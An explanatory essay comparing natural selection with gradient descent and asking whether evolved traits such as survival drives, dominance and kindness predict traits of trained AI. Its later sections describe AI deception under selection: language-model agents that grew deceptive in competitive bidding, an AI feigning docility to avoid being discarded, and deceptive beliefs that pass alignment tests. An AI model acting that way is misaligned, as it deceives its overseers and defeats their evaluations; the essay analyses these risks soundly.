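# Differences between natural selection and gradient descent, and what they mean for predicting AI traits from evolved ones

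## Natural selection, gradient descent and the inference from evolved to trained traits

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs because some heritable variants leave more descendants than others. Gradient descent is the method engineers use to train most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It repeatedly changes every adjustable number in a system slightly, in the direction that lowers a measured error. Both processes produce complex systems that nobody designed part by part, so many writers on AI reason from evolved animals to trained machines. They suggest, for example, that since animals try to stay alive, a capable AI might too, or that since humans are often kind, AI might be kind. Critics answer that the two processes differ too much for such inferences to hold.

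### Natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. First, individuals in a population vary in form, physiology or behaviour. Second, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment. The third condition is heredity, which Lewontin first stated as a correlation in fitness between parents and offspring. A variant's fitness is the number of descendants it is expected to leave in a given environment.

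Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that this version of the heredity condition is too strict. Suppose height is heritable and tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones in one generation, but height makes no difference to reproduction in the next. Fitness is then not heritable, yet the population has become taller. In 1980 Lewontin reworded the condition to require only that offspring resemble their parents in the trait that varies, which avoids this problem. Most people now state the conditions as variation, heredity and differential reproduction.

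The peppered moth in Britain meets all the conditions for natural selection. Apart from some intermediate forms, the moths are either pale and speckled or dark, and one gene determines which. Birds eat the moths that stand out against the bark where they rest by day. Dark moths became common in the nineteenth century, when soot blackened the trees, and have become rare again since about 1970. Some biologists came to doubt that birds were responsible, so Michael Majerus released 4,864 moths in a Cambridgeshire garden over six years and counted those missing four hours after sunrise. He died before publishing his results, which Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012) analysed in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*. In total, 100 of 342 dark moths and 963 of 4,522 pale moths disappeared, and Majerus saw birds take about a quarter of the missing moths. A dark moth's chance of surviving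 the day was about 91% of a pale moth's. Between 2001 and 2007, the dark share of wild moths near Cambridge fell from 12% to 1% without any individual moth changing colour.

A process can meet the three conditions and count as selection while lacking much of what people associate with life in the wild. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so genes are not essential. A struggle over scarce resources is not essential either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster, natural selection is under way. Godfrey-Smith adds that variation need not be random, and that the usual summaries don't distinguish selection by nature from selection by a breeder.

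### Gradient descent

A neural network consists of simple units joined in layers. Each connection has a strength, which engineers call a weight, and the weights fix how the network behaves. A toy network with two weights is enough to show how training changes them. Its one hidden unit multiplies the input by w₁, and its output unit multiplies the result by w₂. (Real networks also bend each unit's result with a non-linear function. As Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, shows, without that function any stack of layers collapses into a single one.)

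Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 3, and the weights start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1. The output is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, which is 2 too low. A common measure of error is half the square of the gap, here ½ × 2² = 2. The gradient is the list of rates at which the error changes with each weight. It is −4 for w₁ and −2 for w₂, so raising either weight would lower the error, and w₁ has twice the effect. The step subtracts from each weight its gradient multiplied by a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ rises to 0.9 and w₂ to 1.2. The output is now 2.16 and the error about 0.35. A second step, using the gradient at the new weights, brings the output to 2.98.

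The general rule for a weight θ, an error J and a learning rate ε is

θ → θ − ε · ∂J/∂θ

and it applies to every weight at once. Testing the weights of a million-weight network one at a time would take about a million runs. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing the gradient, works backwards from the output layer and, as Hanada explains, gets all the derivatives from one forward and one backward sweep. In practice engineers measure the error on a small random batch of examples and draw a new batch for each step. The procedure guarantees only a local minimum, a setting of the weights from which no small change helps. Better settings may lie elsewhere.

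A training run using gradient descent edits a single network in place, with no population or offspring. Under some idealised conditions, however, the equations for gradient descent and natural selection are closely related.

### How developers make a current language model

Developers train a language model in several stages and use gradient descent in all of them. The stages differ in where the error comes from.

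In pretraining, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in an existing text, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, writes the objective as a sum over every position in the text, so each token serves as the correct answer for its position. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion weights, pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, which follows, the model still learns by imitation, reproducing good responses from a much smaller, curated set.

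In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Hanada's derivation shows how this resembles imitation training and how it differs. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and let R be the reward. The gradient of the average reward is the average of R · ∂ log π(y|x)/∂θ over the model's responses. Imitation training also uses the second factor, but here the examples come from the model, and each is weighted by its reward.

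The scores may come from a second model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer, or from a mechanical check. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes comparing an open model's mathematical answers with known solutions and running its code against tests, with a reward only for code that passed every test. NVIDIA finished training with distillation, in which more than ten specialised teacher models guided the final model token by token.

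These stages can repeat. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this part of training, DeepSeek-R1, which made reinforcement learning for reasoning well known, went through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, twice. The later stages have also become more important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements in capability came largely from bigger models and more data, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from work after pretraining and from extra computation when models are used.

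A given difference from natural selection can therefore be large at one stage of training and small at another. During pretraining, the model takes no actions that have consequences and is given the correct answer at every token, neither of which is true of an animal. During reinforcement learning, the model does act, and it may receive only a single pass or fail for a long task, which is rather more like an animal either leaving offspring or not. Humans, who are products of natural selection, also wrote most of the pretraining text, so a model may pick up an evolved trait by copying it, even if the same training process would not have produced it from other data.

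### The form of the inference

Call the inference from evolved organisms to trained systems trait transfer. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. Evolution produced trait T.
2. It did so because of feature F, which belongs to the evolutionary process or to its environment.
3. AI training shares F.
4. So expect trained systems to have T.

People who argue this way seldom state the second step, although most of the disagreement is about it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has argued that natural selection already acts on AI systems and will make them selfish. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) agrees with much of this. He accepts that Lewontin's conditions hold, since AI models vary, later versions descend from earlier ones, and models that fail in the market are dropped. But the conditions also hold for dogs, and breeders have made most dogs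 meek by keeping aggressive animals from breeding. Boudry concludes that selfishness comes from blind selection, where nobody decides who reproduces, and that AI developers are in the same position as dog breeders.

The dogs show that Lewontin's conditions are not enough to produce selfishness, but they are weaker evidence that only blind selection could produce it. Boudry's conclusion also holds only while the breeder keeps control. He agrees with Hendrycks that AI systems left to compete and reproduce in a truly Darwinian setting could become dangerous.

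A difference between the two processes therefore blocks the inference only if trait T depends on the feature that differs. Animals inherit through DNA and neural networks do not, but this is irrelevant to any trait that would have evolved under another system of inheritance. For example, if animals seek rank because they compete for limited food and mates, then dominance depends on rivalry, which can be absent from natural selection, as the bacteria in surplus broth show. To block the inference to dominant AI, a critic has to argue that training lacks the relevant kind of rivalry, rather than that neural networks lack genes.

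For many traits, nobody knows what F is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to be dangerous, concede this in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), where they describe biologists as still exploring guesses about how love and friendship evolved. They take this as a reason to doubt that anyone could reproduce those traits on purpose, which seems right. But the same ignorance weakens confident claims that a difference between natural selection and gradient descent removes kindness, because those claims assume we know what kindness depended on. It also weakens their own suggestion that human friendship owed something to the small size of the genome.

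A successful objection removes one reason to expect T, and the probability of T then depends on the remaining evidence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, whom Boudry quotes, infers that intelligence and survival are separate in AI systems because these systems did not go through natural selection. Their different origin blocks one argument for a survival drive, but it does not show that they lack one, because a survival drive might arise in another way. The best-known argument that it would is instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep itself running, since it cannot reach the goal once it is switched off. Boudry doubts that AI systems will have goals in the required sense, but that is a separate dispute that evolutionary history does not settle.

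Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about a benign trait. They hold that human kindness depended on features that gradient descent lacks, so nobody should count on AI being kind. They recognize that kindness might still arise another way, and try to address this with a further premise, that the problems friendship solved for early humans have other solutions and a different process would probably find one of those. If the premise is true, kindness is improbable unless something specific brings it about. LeCun's position would need a similar premise, that a survival drive also takes something specific to produce, which contradicts instrumental convergence. The two arguments appear to use the differences between natural selection and gradient descent in the same way, but they differ in how many routes lead to the trait.

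### What can differ, and which traits are at stake

"Evolution is different" can refer to three differences from AI training. The first is the search process: natural selection works through reproduction with variation, while gradient descent computes a correction towards a target that developers chose. The second is what is searched. Natural selection changes genomes, which shape a brain only through its development, while gradient descent changes the network's weights directly. (On one view, natural selection therefore corresponds to the design of a learning system, and gradient descent to what an animal learns within its lifetime.) The third is the environment or data: early humans lived in small bands of hunter-gatherers, while a language model is trained on text and artificial tasks.

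It helps to separate these differences because developers can change some of them far more easily than others. A laboratory could already train AI agents in simulated tribes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that this would not produce human values, because the search process and the thing searched over would still be as different from evolution's as before. They doubt that even a second run of evolution, starting from something like a jellyfish, would produce them. But if a trait depends mainly on the environment, as cooperation might when agents deal with each other repeatedly, then simulated tribes could produce it and the other two differences would matter little.

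Several traits come up often in these arguments. A survival drive is a tendency to resist death or, in a machine, shutdown. Dominance is a tendency to seek rank over others or control of them. Kindness is concern for the welfare of others for its own sake. Honesty is a disposition to tell the truth even when a lie would go unnoticed and benefit the liar.

The fifth is a mismatch between goals and what selection favoured. In humans, selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is success at spreading one's genes, including the copies that relatives carry. Yet people pursue pleasure, love and curiosity, and they use contraception. Hanada offers this as a parallel for AI. If a network comes to have its own objective, that objective needs to agree with the training objective only on the training data, just as human desires needed to agree with reproduction only in the environment where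 they evolved. The feature F here is that a system is shaped by its results in a limited range of situations. This feature is very general, and differences in the details of the search may not affect it.

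## The mathematical overlap between the two processes

Under certain assumptions, random mutation followed by selection moves a lineage, on average, in exactly the direction that gradient descent would compute. (Gradient descent minimizes, so here it would be minimizing negative fitness.) This happens even though no organism calculates how its fitness would change with each of its genes, and mutations occur without regard to what would help. The match is the best argument for treating the two processes as variants of one, and so for expecting them to produce similar traits.

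### Selection as a noisy gradient step

Suppose an organism has two heritable numeric traits, x and y, and its fitness is 3x + 4y. The gradient of fitness is (3, 4), so gradient ascent would change x and y in the ratio 3 to 4.

Trial and error can follow the gradient on average without computing it. Suppose we pick a direction at random, create one mutant by moving 0.1 that way and another by moving 0.1 the opposite way, and keep the fitter. If the direction lies along x, the mutations are (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0). They change fitness by +0.3 and −0.3, so the first wins. That step is well off the gradient, and a single step can miss it by almost 90 degrees. But winners are equally likely to veer left or right of the gradient by any given angle, so over many trials the sideways movements cancel and the forward ones add up. The forward movement averages 0.1 × 2/π, or about 0.064, which makes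 the average step about (0.038, 0.051), in the same 3 to 4 ratio as the gradient.

In nature the fitter organism sometimes dies first. Suppose that when two mutants differ in fitness by d, the fitter wins with the logistic probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). Here β is the strength of selection: at zero the contest is a coin toss, and at high values the fitter mutant nearly always wins. Write g for the gradient, δ for one mutation and −δ for its mirror image. The two mutants differ in fitness by 2g·δ, where g·δ is the slope in the direction of δ multiplied by its length. The chance that δ wins minus the chance that −δ wins comes to tanh(βg·δ), so this pair contributes an average step of δ · tanh(βg·δ). For small mutations, tanh(βg·δ) is almost equal to βg·δ. The last move is to average over all directions. If every mutation has length ε and there are n dimensions, each dimension receives an equal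 share, ε²/n, of the squared length on average, and the result is

average step ≈ (βε²/n) · g

With β = 1, ε = 0.1 and n = 2, the multiplier is 0.005 and the average step is approximately (0.015, 0.020). The exact average step is about 6% shorter, because mutations of 0.1 are not vanishingly small. The multiplier acts as a learning rate, but dividing by n makes it tiny for a large network.

The general proof does not assume mirrored pairs or a logistic rule. A parent divides into an exact clone and a mutant, and one of them becomes the next parent. The mutant's chance of winning can follow any rule in which a bigger advantage never lowers that chance and sometimes raises it. When mutations are tiny, the mutant's advantage is g·δ, which depends only on the mutation's length and its angle to the gradient. Two mutations of the same length and at the same angle on opposite sides of the gradient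 therefore win equally often, and their sideways parts cancel. Because uphill mutations also win more often than downhill ones, the average successful mutation points exactly along the gradient.

### Dropping the assumptions

The proof needs six assumptions, and none of them is wholly true of living things:

- Fitness is a fixed function of the genome.
- The genome is a list of continuous numbers, and its length never changes.
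- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are vanishingly small.
- The population never exceeds two.
- Each offspring has one parent, and organisms do not exchange genes.

When mutations aren't symmetric, the average step tilts towards the directions in which mutation produces the most variation. If mutations typically move x twice as far as y, the average step in the example under weak selection is proportional to (12, 4) instead of (3, 4). The lineage still climbs, but less directly, because it moves mostly along x even though fitness rises faster along y.

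Larger mutations also weaken the link, because selection then compares fitness at two separate points, which is only a rough guide to the slope at one of them. Selection can favor a mutant that lands on the far side of a dip in fitness, even though any small step in that direction would have been selected against. Discrete genomes have a similar effect, because there may be no intermediate between two versions of a gene, so their fitness can differ without there being a slope to follow.

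The model extends to larger populations if mutations are rare enough that each one spreads to everybody or dies out before the next appears. The chance of spreading then replaces the chance of winning. Real populations carry many mutations at once, so they don't meet this condition, but the result can still hold if they exchange genes. If all lineages eventually mix, and mutations are too small to affect each other's prospects, whether each one spreads depends only on its own effect. The sum of the mutations that spread again points along the gradient on average. This argument doesn't cover the formation of new species, because separate species stop mixing.

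The hardest assumption to do without is that the fitness function is fixed. If an organism's fitness depends on what its rivals are like, every change in the population also changes the fitness gradient. Variants may settle into stable proportions without any of them taking over, or they may replace each other in cycles. The nearest counterpart in machine learning is self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself. Ordinary training on a fixed set of text is quite different from self-play.

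### Step size and noise

Even when all six assumptions hold, people dispute whether the result should be called an "equivalence". One objection is that the step sizes match only under some rules of selection. The learning rate in plain gradient descent does not depend on the gradient, so a slope twice as steep produces a step twice as long. Under weak logistic selection, doubling the fitness function to 6x + 8y also doubles the average step. But if the fitter mutant always wins, the average step stays at (0.038, 0.051).

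The other objection is that the two processes have different kinds of noise. In stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, the noise comes from the random choice of examples for each batch. If two weights have an average gradient of zero but every example pushes both up or both down, each batch moves them together. In the selection model, neither weight affects fitness on average and mutations favour no direction, so the two drift independently.

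Defenders of the comparison reply that organisms also meet a random sample of conditions, and a drought that favours a change in two traits at once would produce the same kind of correlated movement. They add that engineers use many variants of gradient descent that rescale the steps, and the choice among them seems unlikely to matter to a broad analogy with evolution. Critics respond that engineers keep inventing variants precisely because the differences affect both the speed of training and the kind of solution it finds. This seems right, but whether those differences weaken the analogy depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. Step size doesn't affect whether both processes climb, though it may strongly affect where they stop.

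A more fundamental criticism is that almost any search that tries small random changes and prefers the better ones must move along the gradient on average, because mutation in the model favours no direction and, over very small distances, directions differ only in slope. The proof shows that a suitably simplified version of natural selection belongs to this class of searches, but the class is so large that two members may have little else in common.

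### Variation as a learning rate

Evolutionary biologists arrived at gradients by a different route, through the average of a trait across a whole population. Their starting point is an equation that George Price published in 1970:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w · Δθ)

Here θ is a trait, θ̄ is its average, and w is relative fitness, the number of offspring a type leaves divided by the population average. The covariance in the first term measures how much the trait and fitness vary together. The second term covers differences between parents and their offspring, such as those caused by mutation.

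Suppose half a population has trait value 1 and leaves one offspring each, while the other half has trait value 3 and leaves three each. In the next generation, three quarters have the value 3, and the average has risen from 2 to 2.5. This increase of 0.5 equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. It also equals the variance of the trait (1) multiplied by the slope of relative fitness against the trait (0.5). Variance therefore acts as a learning rate, and if everyone were identical, selection could not change the average however steep the slope.

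Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection (1930) applies this reasoning to fitness itself. In its simplest form, the proportional gain in average fitness due to selection equals the variance in relative fitness. In the example, the average number of offspring rises from 2 to 2.5, a proportional gain of 0.25, and the variance in relative fitness is also 0.25. Selection's contribution can never be negative, although a worsening environment may cancel it.

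The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law*, extends this to learning algorithms in general. He writes any update as

Δθ = M f + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each trait or weight. The metric M rescales the force, so that the same slope produces more movement in some directions than in others. The bias b covers changes that do not come directly from the current force, including momentum, in which an algorithm keeps moving in the direction of its recent steps. The noise ξ averages zero. Natural selection and several training methods then differ in how they fill the four places:

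| Process | Metric M | Force f | Bias b | Noise ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Variances and covariances of the traits | Slope of relative fitness on each trait | Changes between parent and offspring | Chance differences in survival and reproduction |
| Stochastic gradient descent | One learning rate for all weights | Gradient | None | Choice of batch |
| Adam, a widely used variant | A separate rate for each weight, based on past gradients | Gradient | Momentum | Choice of batch |
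| Newton's method | Inverse of the curvature | Gradient | None | None |

The first and last rows resemble each other in substance as well as notation, because in both a matrix multiplies the slope and so affects how far each step goes in different directions. Newton's method takes longer steps where the surface is nearly straight than where it bends sharply, and a population moves further in directions where it varies more. The population's matrix comes from its history, whereas a programmer calculates the matrix for Newton's method from the function being optimised.

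Frank states that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis". He derives it by rearranging the definition of a change in an average and adding a term for noise. Almost any process of improvement therefore fits the law, so the fact that natural selection and Adam both fit it tells us little about whether they would produce similar traits.

### A lineage that climbs log-fitness

The philosopher Daniel Grimmer makes the same complaint in *Direct From Darwin* (2026), calling Frank's law "taxonomic rather than generative". He asks which training algorithms could literally simulate an evolving population, and starts from mutation and selection instead of a general formula for change.

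The organisms in Grimmer's model reproduce asexually and have continuous genotypes. In each generation, selection multiplies the number of individuals with each genotype by that genotype's fitness, and mutation then blurs the distribution slightly. Because fitness does not depend on how common other types are, Grimmer can divide the population into any set of sub-populations, evolve each one separately, and recombine them according to their success. This gives exactly the same result as evolving the whole population at once.

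He chooses sub-populations whose genotypes form narrow bell curves. Suppose one has mean φ and variance σ², and the logarithm of fitness has slope s near φ. Selection multiplies the bell curve by an exponential that grows at rate s, which gives a bell curve of the same width with its mean shifted by σ²s. The sub-population therefore moves up the gradient of log-fitness, with its variance as the learning rate.

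Mutation adds a little variance μ² in every generation, and before long the bell curve would be too wide for the calculation to hold. Grimmer therefore keeps following a randomly chosen part of the lineage. The chosen part is narrower, but its mean differs by chance from the mean of the whole, which adds a random term ξ:

new mean = φ + σ² · ∇log F(φ) + ξ

new variance = σ² + μ² − variance of ξ

The random term must have variance μ² to keep the learning rate constant, and a larger variance to let it fall, as it usually does in training. With the right amount of noise, stochastic gradient descent faithfully simulates this kind of evolution, as do versions of Newton's method and several other algorithms.

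The derivation partly answers the two objections to the simpler proof. The learning rate is the lineage's variance and does not depend on the gradient. Grimmer also lets conditions vary between generations, so the slope changes from one to the next much as it changes from batch to batch in training. But he has to add the random drift to gradient descent, because ordinary training does not contain it. He has to change Adam further, because its momentum can carry a network across a region with no slope, and a lineage has no such inertia. He replaces momentum with extra variance along the directions of past success, which amplifies selection only where a slope exists.

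Grimmer's sub-populations are also a bookkeeping device, since the modeller chooses how wide a lineage to follow and thereby sets the learning rate. A single lineage performs gradient ascent, while the population as a whole consists of all such lineages, including a great many that failed. His *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, which gives an earlier version of the derivation, treats the genotype as a specification of a network's starting weights and its learning rule. There, evolution moves towards a better learner, and the learner's own training is a separate process.

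According to Grimmer, Stephen Whitelam and colleagues showed in 2021 that randomly mutating a network's weights, and accepting or rejecting each change by a rule borrowed from physics, approximates gradient descent with added noise. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, derived a class of evolutionary algorithms from population genetics that is equivalent to stochastic gradient descent in certain settings. Their work also suggests that both processes may favour solutions that tolerate small changes. When mutation rates are high, selection can come to favour genotypes that tolerate mutation over those with the highest fitness, and stochastic gradient descent is thought to favour flat minima, where small changes to the weights do little harm.

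### What agreement about direction licenses

Two searches can have the same average direction at every point and still finish in different places. Grimmer describes a maze in which fitness is constant along the corridors, zero at the walls and higher beyond the exit. Plain gradient ascent that starts in a corridor never moves, because the slope there is zero. A population spreads along the corridors by mutation, losing the members that hit the walls, and eventually gets out.

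His other example is a standard test for optimisation algorithms, a narrow curving ridge that leads to a peak. To keep noisy gradient ascent faithful to his evolutionary model, he had to make the lineage's variance about thirty times smaller than the variance that mutation added each generation. Selection had almost no effect, and the lineage wandered at random. Adam and his modified version of it used the same gradients and climbed the ridge.

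Different internal settings can also produce equally good results. The toy network described earlier, with an input of 2 and a right answer of 3, has no error whenever its two weights multiply to 1.5. Gradient descent from the original starting point settles at about 1.11 and 1.36 and stays there because the gradient is zero. Under mutation and selection, a lineage would keep drifting among pairs such as 0.75 and 2, or 3 and 0.5, because they are all equally fit. These pairs all make the toy network behave the same way, but in a large network, two settings with the same error on the training data may behave differently on other inputs, and could differ in the system's goals or honesty.

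Averaged over many trials, natural selection can follow the same slope as gradient descent, even though mutations are random. This refutes one broad objection to trait transfer, that nothing learned from one process could apply to the other because only gradient descent calculates its steps. The overlap also gives some support to the inference about mismatched goals, since a process that follows a local slope responds only to results in the conditions a system has met.

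The mathematical overlap gives much less support to predictions about survival, dominance or kindness. The proofs work for any smooth fitness function, so they cannot show that two processes maximise the same one. Survival counts towards an organism's fitness by definition, but it is not part of the error that a language model reduces when it learns to predict text. The usual evolutionary explanations of dominance and kindness depend on how other individuals behave, whereas the mutate-and-select proof and Grimmer's derivation each assume that fitness does not depend on the rest of the population. Both therefore exclude the conditions in which those two traits are supposed to have evolved, so neither pessimists about dominance nor optimists about kindness can rely on the overlap.

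## Populations of rivals and a single set of weights

An organism's fitness often depends on its neighbours. A tree that outgrows the trees around it gets more light, but if they all grow taller, none gains an advantage and each has used energy to grow a longer trunk. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because a variant's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. The proofs that link natural selection to gradient descent do not account for this dependence.

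### Hawks and doves

The standard example is the hawk-dove game, which grew out of work by John Maynard Smith and George Price in 1973. Two animals of the same species compete for a resource worth 2 units of fitness. An animal that plays hawk fights until one side suffers an injury, which lowers the injured animal's fitness by 4. An animal that plays dove displays its strength but retreats if the other attacks. When two hawks meet, each wins half the time, so each averages (2 − 4)/2 = −1. Two doves share the resource equally on average.

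| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk's average payoff | −1 | 2 |
| Dove's average payoff | 0 | 1 |

If a share p of the population plays hawk, a hawk averages 2 − 3p and a dove averages 1 − p. Hawks do better when p is below one half and worse when it is above, so selection settles at half hawks and half doves, where everyone averages ½. A population of only doves averages 1, so when hawks invade it, selection halves the average payoff even though it favours the fitter type at every step. This doesn't contradict Fisher's theorem, because each additional hawk worsens the environment for everyone else.

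### Relatives, mates and genes

Populations also contain relatives. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping a relative can spread if rb > c, where r is their relatedness, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and c is the number the helper gives up. Full siblings have a relatedness of ½. Suppose a gene makes an animal give up one offspring so that a sibling can raise three more. The sibling has an even chance of carrying the same gene, so on average the gene gains 1.5 copies for each one it loses, and it spreads.

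Competition for mates can select for aggression even where food is plentiful. A few male elephant seals father most of the pups on a beach by driving off other males, so selection has favoured size and a readiness to fight.

Genes within one body can compete too. Some mice carry a stretch of chromosome called the t haplotype, which disables sperm that lack it. A male with one copy passes it to 90% or more of his offspring instead of half, although males with two copies are sterile or die before birth. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* explains that genes linked on a chromosome replicate at the same time. This limits such conflict, which may be part of the reason chromosomes evolved. The weights of a neural network are an extreme case of linkage, because developers copy or discard them all together, so no weight can end up with more copies than another.

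Recombination, random drift and speciation mainly affect how a population explores genetic variants. Recombination brings together useful mutations that arose in different parents. Drift is change by chance. In an asexual population of N, a new mutation with no effect on fitness has a 1 in N chance of eventually taking over. Speciation splits a population into groups that no longer exchange genes and can adapt to different ways of life. None of these processes directly rewards an animal for harming or helping another, so their absence from training is weak evidence about whether AI systems will be aggressive or kind.

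### A network with no rivals

During pretraining, a network's error on a token depends only on its weights and the text. If another laboratory's network predicts that token better, the first network's error and gradient stay the same. The first network therefore could not lower its error by harming a rival or helping a copy of itself.

Aggression, status-seeking and altruism towards kin evolved because other individuals' success or failure affected how many genes an animal passed on. Pretraining lacks that feature, so this reason to expect those traits doesn't apply to it. The argument seems sound, but it applies to pleasant traits as well. If human kindness evolved through helping relatives and dealing repeatedly with the same neighbours, someone who uses the argument to dismiss dominance in AI cannot also cite human kindness as evidence that AI will be kind. The argument also doesn't cover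 traits that a model picks up from human writing, which is full of rivalry and family loyalty.

Reinforcement learning is a little closer to competition. In group relative policy optimisation, which was used to train DeepSeek-R1, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's credit depends on how far its reward exceeds the group's average. One good answer therefore reduces the credit of the rest. But the model writes the answers separately, so none can interfere with another, and training uses them all to update the same weights.

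Thousands of identical copies of a deployed model may run at once. Hamilton's rule does not predict that they will make sacrifices for each other, even though they share every weight, which suggests a relatedness of 1. The rule describes which genes spread when relatives help each other, and training did not select the weights for the number of copies they would leave. Copies may still cooperate for reasons other than kin selection, such as having the same goals.

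### Putting the rivals back

Some training methods do include rivals. In self-play, which DeepMind used to train its Go program AlphaZero, the opponent improves whenever the network does.

The hawk-dove game shows what this can do to a single set of weights. Suppose a network plays hawk with probability q against an opponent that does so with probability p. Its average payoff is

q(2 − 3p) + (1 − q)(1 − p)

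The slope of this payoff with respect to q is 1 − 2p. If p is below one half, the slope is positive, and gradient ascent makes the network more hawkish. Because the opponent is a copy, p then rises too, and the process stops at one half, where natural selection also stopped.

Suppose instead that the developers reward the network for the average payoff of both copies. When both play hawk with probability p, that average is 1 − 2p², which has a slope of −4p. Gradient ascent now reduces p to zero, and the network always plays dove. The training method and the number of networks are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether the developers choose a reward that counts the opponent's losses.

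Self-play therefore removes the objection that gradient descent has no rivals, but how far the result extends is still unclear. AlphaZero learned to beat opponents at board games and could do nothing else, so its training is little evidence about a general taste for dominance. Language models are a better test because they can carry habits from one task to another. *Evolving Deception* (2026) describes an experiment in which six language-model agents adapted their strategies through repeated competitive bidding. Over 50 scenarios, deception consistently emerged, and the agents increasingly excused or played down what they had done. Competition evidently rewarded deception. However, the agents had already learned from human text, which includes plenty of dishonest salesmanship, so they may have been drawing on an existing habit.

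Population-based training, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, restores a different part of the evolutionary process. Many networks train in parallel by gradient descent, and every so often the weaker ones copy the weights of stronger ones and try slightly different training settings, such as a new learning rate. This meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) connects the method with Lamarckian evolution, in which parents pass on what they have learned.

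However, training a population of networks can reward aggression only if the networks interact. If each works on its own copy of a fixed task, it can displace the others only by doing the task better. DeepMind's 2019 capture-the-flag agents trained as a population and played both with and against each other, so an agent's success depended on how the others behaved, as it does for hawks and doves.

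### Selection among models and their makers

Even if no rivals exist inside a training run, there are plenty outside it, and Hendrycks's prediction of selfish AI concerns this outside competition.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from two premises. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise shape it. Hendrycks interprets heredity broadly, so even a model trained from scratch inherits something if its developers reuse the architecture, data and training environments of an earlier one. The second premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. For example, male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear.

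Hendrycks illustrates the mechanism with an imagined market for AI agents. Careful companies tell their agents never to break the law, while less careful ones tell theirs not to get caught. An agent with the weaker rule has all the law-abiding agent's options and some extra ones, so it will generally earn more, and other companies will copy it. Developers who build altruistic agents fall behind their competitors. As people hand over more decisions to stay competitive, they have less influence over what comes next.

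"Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. Hendrycks says an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often selfish in this sense. The claim that successful AI systems will be selfish is almost trivial under such a broad definition. The claim that they will deceive people and seek power is much stronger, and it depends on the argument about weaker rules.

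Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". He shows that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, but his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from blind selection in the wild, where there is no breeder. Boudry and Friederich also draw on Godfrey-Smith's later work, which places evolving populations on a scale from typical to marginal cases of Darwinian evolution. In typical cases, organisms inherit from very few parents and change in small steps. AI developers borrow freely from competitors and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, so AI systems have tangled lines of descent and natural selection has less influence on them.

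Hendrycks could answer that competition can produce an outcome nobody chose. Boudry and Friederich argue that it need not, and point to aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer in competitive conditions. Airlines that neglect safety lose customers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, because it has far more uses and its designers don't understand its inner workings. But breeders shaped plants and animals long before anyone understood genes, so they think people can direct selection without understanding how a system works inside.

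The comparison with airlines works best for failures that customers can see. Passengers hear about crashes, but a company may never learn that its AI agent has misled a regulator, and if the deception is profitable, the market will reward it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that the outcome depends on the regulations, safety rules and consumer preferences in force, so their conclusion is better read as a claim that selfish AI is not the default than as a prediction that AI will be safe. They also warn that AI could be under full human control and still be dangerous, for example if a military selects its systems for lethality.

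Deception is a harder problem for them. A selfish AI might pretend to be docile so that developers keep it. Boudry and Friederich object that this explanation is circular, since a system that schemes to survive must already be selfish. That is a fair objection for a system that makes plans, but selection can produce deception without planning. A cuckoo's egg fools the host bird although no cuckoo planned the resemblance. Selection needs only variants that look better than they are and judges who can't tell. Boudry and Friederich would still ask why developers wouldn't notice such a trait building up over many generations. One reason, according to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) in *Reply to Boudry*, is that evaluators have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests are poorly suited to finding rare but catastrophic failures.

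### Selecting on an imperfect test

Several models published in 2026 describe what happens when people select AI systems using tests that can mislead them. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026), each simulated AI has a set of beliefs. Every belief has a true value to the world and a separate score on an alignment test, and the AIs with the best scores contribute most to the next generation. A belief counts as deceptive if it scores well but does harm.

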